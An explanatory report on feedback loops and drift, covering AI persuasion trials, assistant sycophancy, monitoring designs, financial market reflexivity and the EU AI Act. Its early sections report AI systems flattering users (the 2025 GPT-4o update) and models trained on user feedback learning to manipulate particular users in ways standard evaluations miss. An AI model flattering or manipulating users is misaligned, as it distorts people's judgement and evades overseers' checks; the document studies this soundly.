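Randomised trials give the clearest evidence that conversations can change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a human trying to persuade them, or to a chatbot that discussed something non-political.

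Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The follow-up is more relevant to drift. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation can have a lasting effect, but a same-day test greatly overstates it. The trials don't show whether effects build up when someone talks to an assistant every day.

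Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the length of its messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and messages of about 55 words instead of 294, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. An operator that shortens its assistant's answers to save money may therefore also reduce the assistant's influence on opinions, and a monitor of answer length would show the change first.

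These AIs were instructed to persuade, and the participants were paid to take part. The trials give a lower bound on performative power when the possible actions include telling the assistant to argue for a policy. They don't estimate how much an ordinary assistant has influenced its users. Evidence on tailoring arguments to each person is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which tailoring made messages significantly more persuasive and another in which it made little difference. If tailoring does matter, tests run from a blank account will understate an assistant's influence on people whose history it knows.

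An assistant can also affect people's judgement without arguing for anything. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a sycophantic model made people about one point more convinced, on the study's rating scale, that they were in the right in a conflict than a non-sycophantic model did. It also made them more inclined to use the model again and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

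### The GPT-4o episode

If people prefer flattery, training a model on their approval can make it more flattering. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2025. On 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by 27 April it could see that the updated model was too agreeable, which included validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

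The update had added a new *reward signal*, a score that training teaches the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, but it did not publish a test of each change separately. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

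OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its stored evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company also ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison on a small number of users, and those given the new version seemed to like it. The test may well have measured approval correctly, but approval was the wrong outcome to rely on because it can rise when answers get more flattering as well as when they get better.

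The episode is evidence that users' approval affects the model's behaviour, which is only half of the loop. The update was probably live too briefly to show whether it changed what users later asked for or approved of.

Other studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to one update. In simulations, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate particular users, and that standard evaluations may miss this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which concerned beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated,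 those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

Such conversations also made up a larger share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models that month, so a model change is one possible cause. Sharma and colleagues point out that different people may have started giving ratings, or that users may have come to trust AI more. Their data can't separate these explanations.

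### A monitoring design for assistants

Suppose an operator finds that requests for a personal decision, such as whether to leave a job, rose from 10% of conversations in January to 16% in July. The operator can explain much more of the rise with four measurements together than with any one of them alone.

**Fixed prompts test the model.** The team reruns January's prompts through the July product. Some prompts should come from simulated users who are mistaken, upset or looking for praise, and the team should score the answers for sycophancy as well as correctness. If July's version gives more direct verdicts on people's lives than January's did, the model has changed. The test can't show whether that change led users to ask for more verdicts.

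**Grouping users by the date they joined shows how much of a change comes from newcomers.** Suppose the share rose from 10% in January to 12% in July among people who had joined by January, while people who joined later are at 20% and supply half of July's conversations. The overall share in July is then 16%. Without the newcomers it would be 12%, so they account for 4 of the 6 points of the increase. To check whether the newcomers were different from the start, the team can compare their first month with the first month of people who joined earlier.

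Comparing cohorts of users can't fully separate the effects of when someone joined, how long they have used the assistant, and what is happening in the world now. Any two of the join date, the length of use and the current date determine the third. Someone who joined in January and has used the assistant for six months is using it in July, so an analyst has to assume something about one of the effects to estimate the other two. People who quit also drop out of the comparison.

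**Random assignment tests the influence of updates.** In January, the operator randomly selects some existing users to stay on the January version. If this group is at 11% in July, while other existing users have risen from 10% to 12%, the updates caused 1 point of that 2-point rise. The other point could come from the outside world, users' growing experience, or the continuing influence of the January version. The operator can also randomly assign newcomers to a version when they sign up, but this misses any effect the assistant has on who signs up.

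Giving both groups the same version for a few days would show whether the 1 point reflects a lasting habit. The team can also replay each group's prompts on both versions to measure prompt adaptation, as Jahani and colleagues did. Replaying works best for the first message of a conversation, because later messages respond to the assistant's previous answer and may make no sense after a different one.

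People kept on an old version for months may miss safety fixes. They also still read emails and hear podcasts shaped by the new version, which contaminates the comparison much as shared data contaminates a recommender's holdout. The difference between them and users of the new version will therefore understate the spread of words and opinions.

**Researchers can test for lasting effects with surveys outside the product.** Months later, they ask both groups about their opinions and decisions, and have them write a paragraph without help. The surveys should include people who have stopped using the assistant. The unaided paragraph is useful because the questions miss anything that respondents don't notice or won't admit.

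Detecting small effects on opinion takes large surveys. An AI that was trying to persuade people had a lasting effect of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 2,700 people per group. An ordinary assistant might have a tenth of that effect on any one opinion, and detecting it would take about 270,000 people per group.

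### Privacy limits

Following someone's conversations for months reveals a lot about them, including their health, relationships and work. Hicke and Tomlinson removed personal details automatically, replaced names with anonymous codes, and reported only averages over more than 200 users. These protections are sensible, but they make rare effects hard to see. If an assistant seriously misleads one user in 1,000, a cohort of 100,000 contains about 100 such users, too few to report as a group under the 200-user rule.

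Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. They could identify actual harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation, for instance by regretting a message the assistant had drafted. If the user came back a week later to say so, the researchers could not have linked the two conversations.

An operator could ask a random sample of users for permission to follow them, though those who agree may have less to hide. It could also calculate a few figures for each user automatically and delete the text. Deleting the text protects users better, but the operator then has no prompts to replay and can't go back to test explanations for the drift that it thinks of later.

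## What trading models show about self-influence

Much of an assistant's influence is never logged. Financial exchanges, by contrast, record every trade and price, and a trader's prediction can often be checked within days. Economists have therefore been able to study for decades how models influence their own data, but they still disagree about the size of that influence.

### Beliefs and formulas that move prices

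The fund manager George Soros popularised the idea of *reflexivity*, in which investors' beliefs about a company affect its share price, and the price can then affect the company. If investors become optimistic, the company can raise money cheaply and expand, and its growth then seems to justify their optimism.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied a more specific case in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). An *option* is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate what an option should cost. At first, prices on Chicago's new options exchange often differed from the formula. Traders then began carrying sheets of the formula's prices, buying options priced below the sheet and selling those priced above it. This pushed market prices towards the formula, so the formula became more accurate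 partly because people used it. Trading also became cheaper in those years, which would probably have brought prices closer to the formula anyway.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related point about government policy in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. A relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their expectations to the policy. For example, suppose a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment because past data show lower unemployment in years of high inflation. Workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears.

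### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Option theory also led to *portfolio insurance*, a strategy meant to stop a fund's value from falling below a chosen floor. The fund sold shares, or contracts tied to a share index, as the market fell.

In a simple version, a fund worth $100 million sets a floor of $80 million and holds shares worth four times the difference between its value and the floor, which is $80 million. If shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $4 million and is worth $96 million. Under the rule, it can now hold only 4 × $16 million = $64 million of shares, but it still holds $76 million, so it has to sell $12 million.

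A single fund can do this without noticeably moving the market. By autumn 1987, however, portfolio insurance covered an estimated $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the presidential task force that later investigated the crash. Suppose each 1% fall made these funds sell enough to push the market down by another 0.5%. Bad news that would have lowered prices by 5% would then lower them by

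5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10%.

If each 1% fall led to another 0.8%, the total would be 25%. On 19 October the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in one day.

Testing portfolio insurance on older prices could not have revealed this danger, because few funds were using it when those prices formed. By 1987, many more people were following the same rule. Nobody knows how far the market would have fallen without it. Share prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, so it can't have been the only cause.

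### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in history reported record losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) argues that one or more large funds probably caused the losses by selling their holdings in a hurry, possibly because a lender had demanded more collateral.

Many of these funds used computers to rank shares by similar features, such as how cheap a company looked relative to its accounts. They bought the highest-ranked shares and *shorted* the lowest-ranked ones, which means they borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. A fund that bought and shorted equal amounts was *market-neutral*, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected it.

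Closing such a portfolio means selling the first group of shares and buying back the second. Suppose another fund has $100 million of its own money, holds $400 million of the first group and has shorted $400 million of the second. If the hurried closing lowers the first group's price by 1% and raises the second's by 1%, this fund loses $8 million. To return to its usual ratio of $4 on each side for every $1 of its own money, it must reduce each side to $368 million. It therefore sells $28 million of the first group and buys back $36 million of the second, which adds to the losses of every fund with a similar portfolio.

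Each fund would have seen its highest-ranked shares falling and its lowest-ranked shares rising. That looks like a model that has stopped working, even if the ranking is as good as before. The fund couldn't see its rivals' portfolios, so it had no direct way to tell whether its model had failed.

In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) identified two waves of selling, one for 45 minutes on 1 August and the other from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They also simulated *market-making*, a strategy that earns money by standing ready to buy and sell. It lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after, so they think that firms using it had temporarily withdrawn their money. The evidence is indirect because it comes from simulated portfolios and reported fund returns rather than records of who sold what. But if they are right, a fund that retrained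 on that week's prices would have fitted its model to a forced sale that was nearly over.

### Returns before and after publication

A trading strategy may seem to stop working because it never worked as well as it appeared to. Researchers who search through enough historical data will find some patterns that arose by chance. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated this *overfitting* from the effect of other people trading on the strategy. They compared how 97 published predictors of share returns performed in three periods. The table applies their average results to a strategy that originally earned 1% a month.

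| Period | Monthly return | New reason for a lower return |
|---|---|---|
| The data in the original study | 1.00% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.74% | Luck in the original data no longer helps |
| After publication | 0.42% | Investors can read the study and trade on it |

Returns were 26% lower in the second period and 58% lower in the third. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop, equal to 32% of the original return, to trading by investors who had learned from the publication. They treat the 26% as an upper limit on overfitting, which is reasonable because part of that decline may be due to investors who found the strategy or read a draft before publication.

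McLean explains in Fortune (2012) that trading on a published strategy brings prices closer to what the companies are worth. This leaves less profit to make, so the trading works against the strategy's prediction.

The market could also have changed for unrelated reasons. A single crash can't explain the average fall in returns, since the studies appeared at different times, but a long decline in trading costs might explain some of it. McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell most after publication for the predictors that had originally looked most profitable. That fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the best original results were partly luck. The higher returns on strategies concentrated in risky shares that are hard to trade are stronger evidence, because other investors would find it costly to compete there. After publication, the strategies' returns also moved more closely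 with those of other published strategies, as we would expect if the same investors had started using many of them.

### A branching ratio of 0.8

Another method uses only the times of events, such as price changes. A *Hawkes process* is a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

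where the sum covers all earlier events. The *background rate* μ represents events with outside causes, such as news. The function φ shows how much an event at time tᵢ adds to the current rate, and its total over all later times is the *branching ratio* n, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

If n = 0.8, one outside event triggers 0.8 events on average, those trigger 0.64, and so on:

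0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4.

The average cluster therefore has five events, and other events triggered four of them, or 80%. If news causes two price changes a minute, the market will average ten price changes a minute. As n approaches 1, the average cluster grows without limit, so researchers call 1 the *critical* value.

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) applied this model to 24 million price changes in a contract tied to the S&P 500 share index. They estimated that, as automated trading spread, n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to between 0.7 and 0.8 in 2007 and after.

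The researchers also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, a credit agency downgraded Greece's debt, and the ratio n stayed in its usual range. On 6 May, in the "flash crash", a large order set off a rush of automated trading, and n rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. Because the falls were similar in size, this is some evidence that n can separate an outside shock from a chain reaction. But these are only two events, and the researchers already knew what had happened on both days.

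Triggered events include people copying one another and traders splitting a large order into small ones, so even a correct ratio of 0.8 doesn't mean that trading models caused 80% of the price changes. The ratio also doesn't measure how much any one firm's model contributed.

### When outside changes pass for feedback

The estimate can also be badly wrong. In a Hawkes process with a constant background rate, if we count events over periods that are long compared with the process's memory, then

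variance of the counts / average count = 1 / (1 − n)².

Independent events give a ratio of 1, so n = 0. If n = 0.8, the ratio is 25.

Now suppose there is no feedback, but half of the hours are quiet, averaging 50 price changes, and half are busy, averaging 150. The overall average is 100. Chance variation within the two kinds of hour contributes 100 to the variance on average, and the difference between them contributes 50² = 2,500, for a total of 2,600. The ratio of variance to average is 26, so the formula gives n ≈ 0.8. An analyst who assumed a constant background would conclude that other price changes had triggered four fifths of the price changes, when in fact they had triggered none.

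This problem is central to a dispute that began when Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, objected that Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of only 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence faded quickly. When they used two-month windows and allowed influence to last much longer, n was close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They also tested the earlier method on simulated markets in which n was always 1 but trading got faster. It wrongly gave a lower n that rose over time, because more of the feedback fell inside the short window each year. They agreed that short-term feedback had increased.

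In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), Filimonov and Sornette replied that two-month windows mix quiet days with busy ones. They simulated independent events, setting each day's rate from the actual number of price changes that day. The true n was zero, but the fitted n stayed near 1 for most of the 14 years. In another simulation, they joined two series with n = 0.5 and background rates that differed by 40%, and the estimate was 0.9. Standard tests of fit did not detect this kind of error.

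They also gave a real example from 18 September 2007, when the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75%. Investors had expected 5%, and trading jumped. Hardiman and colleagues had adjusted for the usual pattern of activity within a day, but that couldn't account for a surprise, so their method would have counted much of this response to news as feedback.

The obvious remedy is to let the background rate vary. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) used a statistical criterion to decide how much it should vary, and strongly rejected n = 1. With the same approach, *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that n depended little on the length of the window. Assuming a constant background caused only a small error in n for windows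 of up to two hours, but an error of up to 0.3 for windows of several days.

I find this side more convincing on whether n is really 1, though Sornette is an author of every paper I cite for it. But a varying background can cause the opposite error if it follows total activity too closely, because it then absorbs the feedback and pushes the estimate of n towards zero. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) argues that slow feedback is inherently hard to tell apart from outside events. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) lets the background change by half-hour and by day, and still finds that a higher background can compensate for a lower n. Some of these versions couldn't be ranked using the statistical criteria.

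*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports that the delays between events can help distinguish events triggered by earlier ones from those with outside causes, which the total rate of events can't do. Triggered events follow earlier ones with a typical delay, whereas outside events arrive regardless of what came before. This method works best when feedback is fast and the outside world changes slowly. It is poorly suited to habits that form over months, because seasons and fashions change over the same period.

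Analysts can also check the method against outside events with known dates. *Exogenous and endogenous factors affecting stock market transactions* did this for the Tokyo Stock Exchange in March 2020. The estimated background rate was low while the Bank of Japan was meeting and high after it announced its decision, as expected if investors were waiting for the news.

### Measures of crowding

Investors call a strategy *crowded* when many funds hold similar positions and might all need to sell at once. Where funds must disclose their holdings, an analyst can measure the overlap directly. Otherwise, the analyst can look for shares that have begun to move together only because the same strategy selects them.

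Dong Lou and Christopher Polk took the second approach with *momentum*, the strategy of buying shares that have recently risen and shorting those that have fallen. They measured how closely the shares in each group moved together after removing the influence of the market and other common factors. When this correlation was high, the strategy later tended to earn less and have worse crashes. The correlation is therefore a useful warning, though it doesn't predict when a crash will happen.

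There were also signs of crowding before August 2007. According to a summary by LeCompte, in *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, Khandani and Lo found that returns on this kind of strategy had been falling since 1995 as more money went into it, and by 2007 it required 4.5 times as much leverage. Funds that borrow more to maintain their returns have to sell sooner when they lose money. But returns could also have fallen because the market became more efficient, so falling returns are weak evidence of crowding unless leverage or similarity between funds has also risen.

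### Regulators' concerns about similar AI models

If many firms use the same AI model, they could crowd into similar positions without copying one another. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, warned in 2024 that shared models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. According to Investment Executive, the FSB also said that limited data on firms' use of AI made these risks hard to monitor.

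The FSB published another report on the subject in October 2025, based partly on a survey of its members, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the FSB again warned of herd-like behaviour. The FSB also proposed indicators for supervisors to track, which A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors* describes. The International Monetary Fund has since raised the same concern and called for better tools to monitor shared AI exposures, according to Business Today's *AI could become the next financial shock*.

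These are warnings, and the evidence so far comes mostly from simulations. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI agents decide whether to withdraw their money from a simulated investment fund. Agents that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. The researchers attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, in which a bad early experience makes an agent avoid an option and so never discover that it is usually safe. Agents based on language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but their decisions were hard to predict when its condition was middling. So the risk depends on the kind of model firms use, as well as how many firms share it.

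Some proposed safeguards apply to one firm at a time. In June 2026, the FSB suggested that firms require human approval when an AI agent makes a transaction above a certain size, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. That could stop one agent from making an expensive mistake, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a hundred agents at different firms from selling the same shares on the same morning, each within its limit. Similarly, a fund that sold to reduce its risk in 2007 was acting sensibly for itself.

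### What carries over to other systems

McLean and Pontiff's comparison is probably the easiest method to borrow. Before launching a model, a team can run it in *shadow mode*, where it makes predictions that nobody sees or acts on. Suppose a model that predicts which cooking videos viewers will finish is right 90% of the time on its training data, 84% in shadow mode and 92% after launch. The six-point drop suggests overfitting or a change in the audience. The eight-point rise suggests steering, or a coincidence such as a television contest in the launch month. A company that launches dozens of models on different dates can average their results to reduce the effect of such coincidences.

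Hawkes models suit videos that people share, since one view can lead to another. Researchers applied them to YouTube views and book sales before 2012, but Filimonov and Sornette point out that those studies selected blockbusters, which tend to have high branching ratios. An analyst would also have to allow for outside publicity, such as a contest, because the views it brings would otherwise look like the result of sharing.

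The 2007 losses are a warning to any operator whose rivals use similar systems, because the operator will count those systems' influence as environmental drift in its own experiments. Detecting that influence would require data from several companies, and most keep their logs private. Khandani and Lo could reconstruct a typical fund's losses because share prices are public, but outsiders have no comparable record of what millions of home pages displayed.

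Markets also have a correcting force that most other systems lack. If a model pushes a share's price too far from the company's value, other traders can profit by trading against it, provided they can hold their positions until the price corrects. There is no similar profit in reversing a cooking habit that a recommender has created.

Other systems have an advantage over stock markets because they allow experiments. A video service can randomly assign its viewers to different recommenders, but nobody can rerun the same stock market. Filimonov and Sornette couldn't determine the size of the feedback from timing alone, even with 24 million price changes, and a hospital with a few thousand patients is far less likely to succeed that way.

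## Choosing a response and stating what the evidence supports

In August 2007, funds had to decide whether to sell before anyone knew what had caused their losses. Operators of other systems often have to act on incomplete evidence too, and a response that suits one cause of drift can worsen drift from another. The table shows what each response does to the video service under each cause.

| Actual cause | Retrain on recent data | Roll back or repair the model | Change the objective or the outputs |
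|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental drift | **Usually right:** the model catches up with its audience | Brings back a model that fits last year's audience | Withholds videos that viewers came to want by themselves |
| Model change | Fits the next model to data that the fault affected | **Usually right:** removes the fault | Leaves the fault in place and adds a second change to investigate |
| Model-induced drift | Treats the system's own influence as demand, and may increase it | Removes the latest update's immediate effect, but habits remain | **Usually right,** unless the operator has good reason to accept the effect |

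### Retraining on the system's own effects

Retraining on behaviour that the system produced is usually the most damaging mistake, because the new model creates more of the same evidence. It is also an easy mistake to make, since many teams retrain on a schedule without checking what caused the drift.

Suppose 40% of a group of patients would return to hospital without follow-up care, and 20% with it. The hospital arranges follow-up for anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so the patients get follow-up and only 20% return. Engineers retrain the model on that result, and it now predicts 20%. The hospital stops the follow-up, and 40% return. After the next retraining, the model predicts 40% again.

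Fybish and Susnjak list this kind of oscillation among the risks of retraining, along with underestimating the risk for patients who don't get the intervention. When forecasts of death lead doctors to withdraw treatment, retraining on the resulting deaths causes the opposite error and makes the model overestimate the risk for similar patients.

When drift has several causes, the team can use different data for different purposes. In the four-group comparison, viewers in the holdout, who stayed on the frozen model, had reached 24% cooking, and live viewers 30%. The team could use the large live log to learn which cooking videos suit which viewers, and the holdout's 24% to decide how much cooking to offer overall. The service would then follow most of the change in the outside world without treating the effect of its own updates as public demand.

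If the cause is still unclear, the team can compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose delaying retraining for a month costs $10,000 if the drift is environmental, and retraining costs $50,000 if the drift is model-induced. If p is the probability that it is model-induced, retraining now has the lower expected cost only when

50,000p < 10,000(1 − p),

which means p must be below one sixth. A team that thinks the two causes equally likely should wait and run a test.

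### When retraining settles

The mixture model of Lee and Zrnic shows when repeated retraining can keep up with both kinds of drift. A share α of the data comes from outside the model's influence, and the rest responds to the model with sensitivity ε. If the error function is well-behaved, each round of retraining satisfies

new distance ≤ [(1 − α)εβ/μ] × old distance,

where both distances are from the model that is performatively stable under current conditions. The other two symbols describe the error function:

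- β is the most that the correction a case calls for, meaning the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters, can change per unit of change in the case;
- μ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best fit.

A given change in the data moves the retrained model more when β is large and less when μ is large. For a single forecast scored by squared error, β and μ are equal, so the distance halved each month in the earlier example, where each extra point in the forecast added half a point to the cooking share.

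Suppose εβ/μ is 1.2. If all the data respond to the model, the bound allows the distance to grow by 20% each round, so retraining may still converge but isn't guaranteed to. If a quarter of the data comes from outside, the factor is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and retraining must converge as long as the outside data stay the same. Even then, 35% of the original distance can remain after ten rounds.

The disadvantage of outside data is that the stable model moves when they change. If α stays constant, Lee and Zrnic's limit on this movement is

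movement of stable model ≤ αβ / [μ − (1 − α)εβ] × change in the outside data.

With β = μ and the same numbers, the multiplier is 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5.

For the video service, suppose cooking's share starts at 20% in both parts of the data and the forecast is also 20%. A television contest then raises the share to 24% in the outside quarter. If engineers leave the forecast alone, the overall share rises by one point, to 21%. If they keep retraining, the recommender shows more cooking each time the forecast rises, and cooking's share in the part of the data it affects rises by 1.2 points for each point added to the forecast. The overall share then rises to 21.9%, 22.7% and eventually 30%, a ten-point increase instead of one. After each round, the engineers would find that viewers wanted slightly more cooking than the model had forecast.

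The stable model can also change when the outside world doesn't. For example, if more viewers start arriving through search, α rises, and the data change unless the outside and affected parts were already alike.

Lee and Zrnic tested the trade-off using credit records and simulated applicants, some of whom changed their features to get better scores. When the other applicants' features kept the same distribution, a larger share of them helped retraining stay close to the stable model. When their average features changed at random every round, a larger share made this harder. An operator therefore can't assume that a large share of data from people who don't respond to the model makes retraining safe, and should also measure how quickly the distribution of that data changes.

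### A stable model can be the worst one

Fybish and Susnjak point out that retraining can even settle on the model with the highest error after deployment. A simple case shows how.

Suppose viewers finish 50% of cooking videos when the service forecasts 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that share by 0.8 points because the service promotes the videos more. A forecast of 50% is stable, and its average squared error is 0.25. If the service forecasts 90%, viewers finish 82%, and the error is 0.15. Repeated retraining then lowers the forecast to 82%, then 75.6%, and so on towards 50%, while the error rises towards 0.25, the highest error any forecast would have once the service used it.

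Finding a better model is harder than checking for stability because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it means comparing each possible model on the data it would produce. Lee and Zrnic analyse a search method in which the operator gives slightly different models to two halves of the population, compares their errors, and moves towards the better one. One set of conditions that guarantees this method works includes (1 − α)εβ/μ ≤ 1/2. Retraining can therefore be certain to settle even when this guarantee does not cover the search for the lowest error.

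In the example, the factor is 0.8 and the search can go wrong. If it starts above 50%, it moves towards a forecast of 100%, where viewers finish 90% of the videos, and if it starts below 50%, it moves towards zero, where they finish 10%. The error is 0.10 at both end points. Prediction error doesn't measure which outcome is better for viewers, so the operator needs a separate measure of that, such as whether viewers are still glad a month later that they watched.

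### Changing the outputs or accepting the effect

An operator can reduce an unwanted effect by changing the model's objective or limiting what it shows. The video service could optimise for viewers' later ratings instead of minutes watched, or cap how quickly any category grows on a viewer's home page. Later ratings may also depend on habits the recommender has created, so the service should test the change against a holdout.

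Some effects of a model's predictions are worth keeping. Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing views discussed by Khosrowi. The *appraisal view* treats a prediction's influence as potentially beneficial, while the *mitigation view* holds that it should be counteracted. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let values shape a model in ways that damage its credibility, and the second may give up real benefits.

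The disagreement is easier to handle if the operator separates the forecast from the decision about how to use it. A hospital can estimate, as accurately as possible, the risk of readmission if patients get no follow-up, then openly choose to prevent as many readmissions as it can. When an operator accepts an effect, it should record its size, who benefits, who might be harmed, who made the decision, and when they will review it. Otherwise a later team may mistake the effect for an outside trend and retrain the model on it.

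### Writing a finding that an auditor can test

A finding about the cause of drift should state five things:

1. the size of the change attributed to each cause;
2. an interval showing how far chance could have affected each figure;
3. the design that produced the figures, including what the operator compared the system with;
4. the assumptions behind the design;
5. the results that would overturn the finding.

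The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. In the four-group comparison, with 10,000 viewers per group, the 95% interval for the updates' estimated 6-point effect is about 5.2 to 6.8 points. If live viewers' data leaked into the holdout's rankings, the true effect could be 8 points, which is outside that interval. A larger experiment would narrow the interval but would not correct the bias from leakage.

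A sound claim about the running example might read:

> Cooking rose from 20% to 30% of watch time on the live system. Model updates since the reference date caused 6 points of this rise (95% interval 5.2 to 6.8). The other 4 points (3.4 to 4.6) also appeared under the frozen reference model. We randomly assigned viewers to the live system or the frozen one (the holdout) on the reference date and measured 10,000 viewers per group in the same week. When we moved a random group of live viewers to the frozen model, their cooking share was 3 points below the live group's and 3 points above the holdout's (2.2 to 3.8 for each difference). The second difference includes the effects of both habits and stored viewing histories. We assume that live viewers did not affect the holdout through shared data, new videos or friends, and that the two systems did not cause different kinds of viewer to leave.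 We do not estimate the influence of the reference model itself. We will withdraw the 6-point estimate if replay shows that the frozen model changed, or if a comparison of isolated groups puts the effect outside 5 to 7 points.

An auditor could recompute the figures from the assignment list and logs, check that both groups started near 20%, and rerun stored inputs through the frozen model. The auditor could also compare the groups on something the updates shouldn't affect, such as the time of day viewers first open the app. The operator should write the last paragraph before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to choose conditions the results already meet.

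An overstated claim could use the same data:

> Our experiment proves that the recommender caused 60% of the growth in the public's appetite for cooking.

The 60% figure is arithmetically correct, since 6 is 60% of 10. But the experiment compared two versions of the recommender, so it measured the effect of the updates, not the effect of having a recommender. About half of the 6 points would disappear as soon as viewers went back to the frozen model, so that half isn't evidence of a lasting appetite. The viewers of one service also aren't the general public, and the claim includes neither an interval nor a result that would count against it.

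If the operator has only ordinary logs, they can soundly claim only that cooking rose by ten points and that the cause is unknown. A team may find that embarrassing to report, but reporting it gives the next team a reason to set up a holdout.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about feedback loops in *high-risk* systems, which include software for judging people's creditworthiness but not ordinary video recommenders. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of such systems must, if the systems keep learning after release, design them so that biased outputs feed back into later inputs as little as possible, if at all. They must also take suitable measures to mitigate any such loops.

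This rule in Article 15(4) leaves out much model-induced drift. A credit model can change how applicants behave even if it learns nothing after release. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers replace it with a retrained version every month. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's wider robustness provisions, including Article 15.

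Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, which it calls *post-market monitoring*. As reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), the article requires them to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime. The data must let them evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act, so a provider whose system keeps learning would have to watch for feedback loops. The article doesn't mention holdout groups or random perturbations, and a provider that tracked only accuracy could mistake steering for better performance.

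Amendments in July 2026 changed the timetable. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans under Article 72 | Due by 2 September 2027 |

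The amendments did not postpone Article 72, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check start only in December 2027 or August 2028. The monitoring duty therefore seems to have little practical effect yet.

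Many existing systems may also remain outside the Act for longer. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems released before the relevant rules start only if their designs later change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

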